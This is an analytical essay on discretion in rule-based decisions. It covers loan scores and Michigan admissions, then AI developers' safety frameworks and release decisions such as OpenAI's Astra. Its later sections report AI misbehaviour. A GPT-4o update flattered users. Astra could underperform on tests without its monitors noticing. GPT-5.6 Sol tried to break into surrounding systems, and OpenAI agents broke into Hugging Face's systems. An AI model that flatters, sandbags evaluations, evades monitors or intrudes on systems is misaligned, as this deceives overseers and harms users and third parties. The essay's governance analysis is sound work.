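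For loans, the score made estimates more accurate and cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet participants refused about as many loans as they did without it (23.1%, against 22.1%). In simulations where the score changed only the estimates, refusals fell to 14.9%. Green and Chen conclude that seeing a score made people more averse to risk at every level. Participants did not seem to notice the change, since those who saw a score said they supported basing decisions on risk less than those who did not see one.

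The loan result may also arise because people are bad at putting numbers on risk. Someone may say "40%" when she means "fairly low", then switch to "20%" after seeing the algorithm's figure, though her view of the applicant hasn't changed. Her decisions would then stay the same, which would appear in the model as greater aversion to risk. The participants were also lay people making hypothetical decisions about strangers. Green and Chen reply that judges share many lay biases, but Virginia's judges came to use their scores less over time, so any such effect may fade in a real court.

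### Points and holistic review at Michigan

An institution can also hide its trade-offs by never writing them down. In 2003, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about race in admissions at the University of Michigan. The undergraduate college scored applicants on a 150-point scale and generally admitted those with 100 or more. Applicants from an underrepresented racial minority received 20 points, as much as for a full grade point in their school average. The law school's staff read each file as a whole without assigning points, considered race as one factor among many, and aimed for a "critical mass" of minority students.

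In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Court struck down the points system because it gave every minority applicant the same 20 points rather than considering each one as an individual. The same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it upheld the law school's holistic review, five to four.

Two of the dissenters in *Gratz* thought this rewarded concealment. Justice Souter objected to a constitutional rule under which "the winners are the ones who hide the ball". Justice Ginsburg preferred a fully disclosed programme to one that reached similar numbers through "winks, nods, and disguises". The points table let anyone see exactly how much race counted, compare it with the 3 points for an outstanding essay, and argue for a different number. A law school admissions reader might give race more or less weight than the college did, and might not know how much she gave it.

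The majority answered that the same racial background may have meant very different things in two applicants' lives, and that someone who reads both files can take that into account. This resembles the argument for letting officials override a score. However, the Court found a uniform weight unlawful because it is identical for everyone, which also makes it easy for outsiders to inspect.

Michigan's voters banned racial preferences at public universities in 2006. In 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, although both used holistic review. Universities may still read files as a whole and consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life. But a university that kept favouring some racial groups would have a strong reason not to say so, and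 holistic review would make the favouritism hard to prove.

### Looking for concealment in the records

An outsider who suspects that human review is only nominal can start by checking how often reviewers agree with the score. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's early advice that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree and cannot demonstrate a genuine assessment. Routine agreement is not enough on its own, because a perfect reviewer would agree 99% of the time with a rule that errs in 1% of cases.

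Comparing cases just above and below the cut-off reveals more. Suppose a lender has a cut-off of 600 but tells applicants that its staff weigh the whole file. Applicants who score 599 and 600 are nearly identical on average, so staff who weigh everything should approve similar shares of both. If they approve 4% at 599 and 95% at 600, the cut-off is determining the outcome. A smaller jump could be legitimate where a score creates a presumption. The test also assumes that nobody has altered inputs to get applicants over the cut-off, as the European bank's loan officers did.

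Faulty scores, like those in Allegheny County, offer another way to check whether reviewers are using their own judgment. If they follow wrong scores as faithfully as right ones, their review adds nothing. Computer logs may also show that a reviewer approved forty files in ten minutes or never opened the documents behind the score.

When officials give only general reasons, an outsider can compare the wording across cases. A phrase that appears in nearly every refusal, as in some parole decisions, doesn't explain why one applicant failed and another succeeded. The outcomes may then reveal an unstated rule. Chief Justice Rehnquist looked for one in his dissent in *Grutter*. He noted that Black applicants made up 9.7% of the law school's applicants in 1995 and 9.4% of those it admitted, and that by 2000 these shares had fallen to 7.5% and 7.3%. He inferred that the school was matching its admissions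 to the applicant pool. The majority replied that the minority share of enrolled students had varied between 13.5% and 20.1%, too widely for a quota. Rehnquist's figures are better suited to the question, since the school controlled whom it admitted but not who accepted.

The officials may also not share a common rule. If they differ on similar cases as much as Angelova's bail judges did, the result depends partly on who read the file. Testing for this requires a record of each case, including the refusals, with the score, the official and the stated reasons. OQ had only her own score and a refusal letter, so she could not have made any of these comparisons.

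## Where human judgement enters AI developers' release rules

AI developers' safety frameworks usually describe dangerous capabilities in words and leave the company's staff to decide whether a model has them. Other people can therefore rarely check the result as they could check a parole score, by adding up the points. A parole board can use its judgement to override a score that already exists, but most of these frameworks produce no result until someone has made a judgement.

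Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, both publish detailed frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year. The company was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks.

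Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at biology and wants to release it. Someone must already have decided how much skill is too much. Staff must then judge whether the model has reached that level and whether the safeguards are good enough, and someone has to sign off on the release. The company can also change its release policy.

### Setting the capability threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. Neither company puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly". If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, one reviewer could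 say the risk had doubled and another that it had hardly changed.

Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its top level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model that only made an attack easier would fall below it.

The thresholds for automating AI research contain numbers, but no test can show directly whether they have been met, because staff have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic will treat its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each triple over some period, for a ninefold gain, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in the same time. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or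 progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A company whose progress tripled because of AI would meet Anthropic's speed criterion but not OpenAI's.

Companies also choose which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 OpenAI used these criteria to remove persuasion from the framework and to move nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense for a rule that relies on tests, but it leaves the least understood dangers without a threshold.

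### Judging whether a model has reached it

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" fixed in advance. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. If the biology model scores above the threshold, the committee can still ask for more evidence, such as a study by outside experts, before it decides. Its finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the threshold is a warning but does not determine the finding. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A model that scores just under the threshold therefore warrants caution, but the framework sets no safety margin.

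Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more mechanical, with some tests specified in advance and a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level. In October 2024 the company replaced the specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, explaining that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that its newest model was below the threshold, but to avoid relying on that judgement alone, it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

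xAI came closest to a scoring rule. Its framework of August 2025 made deployment depend on two test results. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will state things it does not believe. Anyone who had the results could check whether xAI had kept to its rule. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed, and neither figure shows how much harm the model could do if someone got round its refusals. A developer could also train a model on questions resembling the test, much as the European loan officers edited applications until they passed.

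### Judging whether the safeguards suffice

Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. For the biology model, staff would list the ways someone could misuse it and match each with a safeguard. They might train the model to refuse, add software that blocks dangerous answers, and limit some features to vetted laboratories. They would then report how well each safeguard worked in tests and how much risk remained. The framework includes tables of possible safeguards, but OpenAI describes them as illustrations, not a checklist.

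Anthropic used to specify lists of controls for more capable future models. It now calls such lists "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. It concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. This standard is only a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet it alone. It does promise to keep protections for the biology model at least as strong as the existing ones, which is a more modest commitment but easier to check.

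Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, an internal governance body must find a system's safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system's risk is acceptable.

The firmest wording concerns OpenAI's Critical threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it decides what ends the halt. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026.

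### Signing off

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group's participation. The board of directors can reverse these decisions.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. But the Responsible Scaling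 Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which presumably include whether a case depends heavily on that argument.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person he designates |
| Check on that decision | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Board may reverse it |
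| Outside review | Required for some reports; reviewers comment but cannot block | When the company considers it warranted and feasible |
| Must publish | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, with redactions | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions |
| Amends the policy | Board, after consulting the trust | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |

If OpenAI's chief executive released the biology model against the group's advice, that would be a permissive override. A Michigan parole board that departs from its guidelines must give a written reason of a specified kind. OpenAI must publish its reasoning for a major release, but the framework does not require it to publish the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, so they could notice an override more easily than outsiders could.

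The group's role may also have changed. Under the 2025 framework, it reviews every covered deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before each new stage of training and use, and adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That could mean a smaller role, or it could just reflect that the new reviews cover far more decisions than public releases alone.

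Anthropic requires outside review of a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see nearly everything, and publish their disagreements. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report.

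### Amending the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The company must publish each new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026 and revised the threshold for AI research in April and July.

The July revision addresses a case that the earlier wording left open, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes, such as a chip shortage, slow it by as much, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend would give no reason to expect runaway acceleration. This fits the threshold's purpose of catching AI systems that rapidly improve their successors. Anthropic also admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". But other duties, including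 outside review and some promises to delay development, depend on the same definition, so reading the threshold more narrowly makes them less likely to apply too.

An older set of amendments shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer is adjusting a rule or giving it up. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new policy doubled the interval between rounds from three months to six. It had not designed one group of tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and the new policy dropped the precise figure. It had replaced some specified tests without updating the policy, and it rewrote the ambiguous wording. In the fourth case, staff had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. This was the only case in which Anthropic kept the expectation, and it started tracking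 the gaps.

Anthropic's main reasons for the changes were that a three-month schedule led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set a precise buffer. It disclosed the lapses itself and said they posed minimal risk. Still, one lesson it drew from missing its own requirements was that the policy needed "more flexibility".

OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group comments on proposed changes and the leadership decides, as it does for releases.

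### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

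These conditions prevent a developer from quietly relaxing its safeguards, but they do not prevent a gradual race to the bottom. For example, developers A and B might both have a clause like OpenAI's and safeguards that let through 1 dangerous request in 1,000, while developer C's safeguards let through 20. A and B could each loosen their safeguards until they let through 19, arguing that a criminal would use C's model anyway. Both would still be more protective than C, but the least careful developer would in effect have set the standard for all three. If C later fixed its model, a clause like OpenAI's would not oblige A or B to tighten their safeguards again.

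OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary reviews. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments". The duty to announce an adjustment is in the separate clause on rivals, so a comparison could influence a routine approval without an announcement.

Anthropic, by contrast, commits to being stricter under certain conditions. If it has a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it has matched those measures.

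Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is perhaps the most likely case. The promises also don't apply when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether they apply. In those cases, it may go ahead. If its argument relies on the risks that others already pose, however, it needs approval from both the board and the trust and must explain the comparison in its risk report.

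### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that commitment with the narrower promises about competitors.

Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

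In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argued that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice, though it thought the net effect would depend on how Anthropic used the new policy and how other companies reacted.

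Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge. If so, the rewrite removed a real protection; otherwise, the old text was misleading employees and the public. As a compromise, Anthropic could have kept the general duty to pause and added an exception for the case it feared, in which careless rivals overtake a company that stops. It would then have had to show that the exception applied. Under the new policy, the duty to delay applies only if there is strong evidence for one of the listed situations, so the default under uncertainty is now to go ahead.

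Anthropic repealed the pledge openly and gave its reasons, so the rewrite was not erosion. GovAI seems to have feared erosion if Anthropic had kept the pledge.

Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it added a sentence in April to make this clear. It did so in November 2026, halting the general release of new advanced models and delaying the early training of its next model by six weeks (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that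 Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find this out in time.

The November pause shows that discretion can make a company more careful than its rules require. But the same people can also decide to end the pause, whereas the old pledge would have required adequate safeguards first. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the new steps over time.

### A review of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions.

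Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's immaturity can't fully explain the low scores. The gap between the best existing practices and the median company was widest for governance, at 75% versus 20%. Companies could presumably copy those practices without waiting for better science.

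Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. "May consider" leaves less to check than even a vague duty, because a company can comply just by raising the idea of a pause in a meeting. If it had promised to pause when risks were "unacceptable", people could at least dispute whether they were.

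Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers thought could weaken standards across the industry. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. Where a company published no list of changes, outsiders had difficulty telling sensible adjustments from weakened commitments.

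The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague framework may be careful in practice. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement and gave more credit for having a commitment than for its quality. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy that it replaced two months later. The finding about unclear authority fits OpenAI less well, since its framework states plainly that the leadership decides and the board may reverse its decisions.

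### How far the comparison with parole and credit holds

Banks can check a credit score against thousands of loans. AI developers can't check their thresholds in this way, because the events they fear are rare and perhaps have never happened. Suppose a developer has released 30 models without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk *p*, the probability of such a clean record would be

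(1 − *p*)³⁰

If each release independently had about a 9.5% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through thirty releases without one. Thirty uneventful releases are therefore compatible with a far higher risk per release than anyone would accept. Smaller incidents and near misses provide some evidence, but someone has to judge what they imply about the risk of a disaster.

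The usual argument for following a rule depends on comparing the predictions of formulas and clinicians with actual outcomes. That argument is weaker for an AI capability threshold, which has no such record and is really an expert judgement written down earlier. A later judgement, made with the finished model at hand, may well be better informed, but the earlier one has the advantage of being made before there was a launch date to meet or a rival's new product to answer. A framework is therefore more valuable as a promise than as a prediction, and making it easy to amend can undo that value even if nobody ever overrides a threshold.

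Discretion is also more necessary because each model is new. A parole board sees many prisoners who resemble earlier ones, whereas a new model may have abilities that no existing test covers and may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, and OpenAI plans for the possibility that models will deliberately underperform. A bank can check a loan applicant's stated income against her account, but an AI developer may have no comparable check on a model's test results. Somebody at the developer therefore needs the authority to reject a reassuring result. Doing so would be a restrictive override, which does more good than harm even with a fairly unreliable reviewer if wrongful approvals are much worse than needless refusals.

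Fear of blame gives parole boards a reason to be strict, but AI developers mostly have the opposite incentive because they earn money from releases. Scripps News reports that Amodei called Anthropic's recent postponements "costly delays". Developers may have more in common with the loan officers whose bonuses depended on how much they lent. A catastrophe would hurt the developer too, but much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

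The small number of decisions also makes erosion harder to detect. Angelova and colleagues could draw on tens of thousands of bail cases. A developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, about models that differ from one another, so its conformance rate would be of very little use. But outsiders can read the reasons for each decision closely, which they can't do for Alabama's parole decisions. How much they learn depends on the company's candour. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI very informative, but doubted that anyone could specify a report that a company would find hard to game.

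AI developers can amend their own release rules, much as Texas's parole board can change its own approval ranges. But the Texas board answers to the legislature, and New York's parole board answers to the courts. An AI developer answers mainly to its own board, although, as Stelling and colleagues note, California can now fine large developers that violate their own frameworks. Customers and investors who want a model released can lobby the company directly, but people the model might harm have no hearing at which to object and may not know that anyone is making a decision.

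Employees are in a better position to object. Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, promises to investigate, and must notify the board if it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk. But employees can report only breaches, and when the policy calls for a "strong argument", an employee who merely finds the argument weak has little evidence of a breach.

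## How AI release decisions have been made in practice

One way to judge a release decision is to compare it with the developer's published rule at the time. The decision was looser than the rule if it allowed something the rule would have held back, and stricter in the opposite case. Because the rules are vague, it is sometimes debatable whether a decision was looser or stricter.

### Two early cases

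In late 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before the public could use them. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The company had started the test before the board reviewed it, without anyone weighing a threshold or interpreting an unclear clause. The public found out more than a year later because a former OpenAI employee talked to a reporter.

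In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because the update did well in tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. It called the launch a mistake and promised to let concerns like the testers' block future launches even when the metrics looked good.

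None of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery, so the testers had noticed something the tests didn't cover, much as in Meehl's broken-leg example. But one success doesn't show that testers' unease is a good guide in general. That depends on how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI has not published.

### Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold for AI research was the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had tested the previous model, Opus 4.5, on tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler, and had also surveyed its staff. Opus 4.6 did so well on most such tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees, according to the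 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that none of the 16 people asked thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it.

These employees probably knew things that the tests missed, since they worked with the model and knew what the job involved. But there were only 16 of them. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, there would be a 5% chance of getting no "yes" answers when 17% of the staff would have said yes. A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't help if the staff all overlooked the same things, or if they were inclined to judge that the model fell short because their employer wanted to release it. They also had to predict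 what other people could build in three months.

METR had estimated how long a task several Claude models, including Opus 4.6, could complete, and many people had used Opus 4.6 by the time METR wrote its review. Someone could agree with Anthropic's conclusion based on this other evidence without putting much trust in the survey. Mowshowitz took roughly this position in *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi). He thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers about Opus 5.

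For several later models, Anthropic relied on comparisons with models it had already assessed. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable existing one. In June, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the research threshold because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that it would act against its developers' intentions) the company had already judged very low.

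This is a reasonable use of tests that have become too easy, because a test that can't show whether a strong model is below the threshold may still show which of two models is weaker. But the argument for Sonnet 5 works only if Anthropic was right about Mythos 5. The method also can't be used to clear a model stronger than everything before it, which is where a mistake would matter most. For such a model, somebody still has to make the kind of judgement the 16 employees made.

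### The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI was being cautious when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. Outside tests suggested that it might not have. The security company Irregular reported in *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and performed much like its predecessor. The model did well on short, well-defined tasks, scoring 86% on network security, but lost track of its reasoning over longer ones. Irregular described the High label as a conservative choice.

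The dispute was about what the label required. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before the company releases the model to outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI introduced misuse safeguards. According to its *Cyber Safety*, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing credentials, and sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

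The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law because it did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, though OpenAI also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

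The OpenAI framework gives some support to both readings. The entry for High cyber capability includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. A separate entry on long-range autonomy lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model is also High or Critical in some area. That entry would be partly redundant if every model with High cyber capability already needed misalignment safeguards, which counts in OpenAI's favour.

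The Midas Project's reading of the framework's wording seems better, because someone checking what OpenAI must do would naturally look at the list of safeguards. But that list ties the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use, so the clearest breach would be OpenAI's own use of the model, not the public release. On the facts, Irregular's results give OpenAI some support, since a model that loses track of a task over several stages probably lacks long-range autonomy. However, the framework lists such autonomy as a subject for further research and sets no threshold for it.

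OpenAI says it clarified the framework's intent in the safety report released with the model. The clarification would be more convincing if the company had published it before it had a model whose release depended on how the framework was interpreted. OpenAI used its discretion both to apply a stricter label than the evidence clearly required and to interpret the duties attached to that label narrowly.

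### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Hardened systems are specially protected against attack. A model can also meet the threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

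OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI treated the score with caution because Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Openly replacing a faulty test like this corrects the evaluation process without eroding it.

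OpenAI's security experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They could supervise for safety but not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

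Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many" systems, and cited Irregular. OpenAI applied the label anyway, so it was probably stricter here than the wording required.

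OpenAI relied more on numbers for biology, where it did not find Astra to be Critical. It used four tests of whether a model can predict the results of real experiments, reasoning that this skill might help an expert design a new pathogen.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which altered viral shells will package successfully | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
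| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The cut-offs also came from judgement. OpenAI based the last three partly on internal discussion and a survey asking 14 outside experts where to set them, and described the task as difficult. Anthropic instead asked its staff whether the model had crossed the line. OpenAI's approach offers more protection against wishful thinking, provided the experts choose the cut-off before anyone knows the model's score.

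Low scores are also reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, without its monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported that Astra did this on its own.

### The framework's duty to halt

At the Critical level, the framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI stopped a lot of work that summer, but selectively and partly because of a separate incident. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks.

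On 7 August OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported that some Astra training met the new rules, while a "significant number" of other tasks were still paused. The company's largest planned training run was also on hold. According to OpenAI, that run was for future versions of Astra and restarted on 28 August, four days before the company classified Astra as Critical.

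Whether this complied with the framework depends on which section applied. A separate section covers models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, and requires additional safeguards during development but not a halt. For most of August, OpenAI had neither ruled out the Critical level nor confirmed it, so that section arguably applied and a selective pause was enough. The 1 September announcement then classified Astra as Critical and set out the safeguards required at that level. If the duty to halt began with that classification and ended once OpenAI had specified the safeguards, it began and ended with the same announcement.

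A stricter reader would say that OpenAI should have updated the framework first, as it had expected to. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. So, with a release approaching, the same people were deciding both what a Critical model needed and whether Astra had it.

OpenAI nonetheless reported that its precautions brought great cost and delay to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The Hugging Face break-in may have prompted these precautions more than the framework did, since the two-week pause came after the break-in but before OpenAI had classified any model as Critical.

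### Astra's release

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI initially gave access to only a small group of testers.

The framework allowed this arrangement but did not require it. It lists access for trusted users as one of several possible safeguards and leaves the company to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient together. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card does not include the recommendation, so outsiders can't see whether the group had reservations.

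Members of the public would be using the same underlying model as the testers, with its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring standing between them and its most dangerous skills. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once:

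1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as software that detects misuse and a stricter setting for suspicious accounts. The calculation only shows why no one can tell from the 91.5% figure alone whether the risk is low enough. Someone also has to judge how well the other defences would catch what the model lets through.

The safeguards also had to address the risk that Astra would launch an attack without being asked. OpenAI tested this by giving models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

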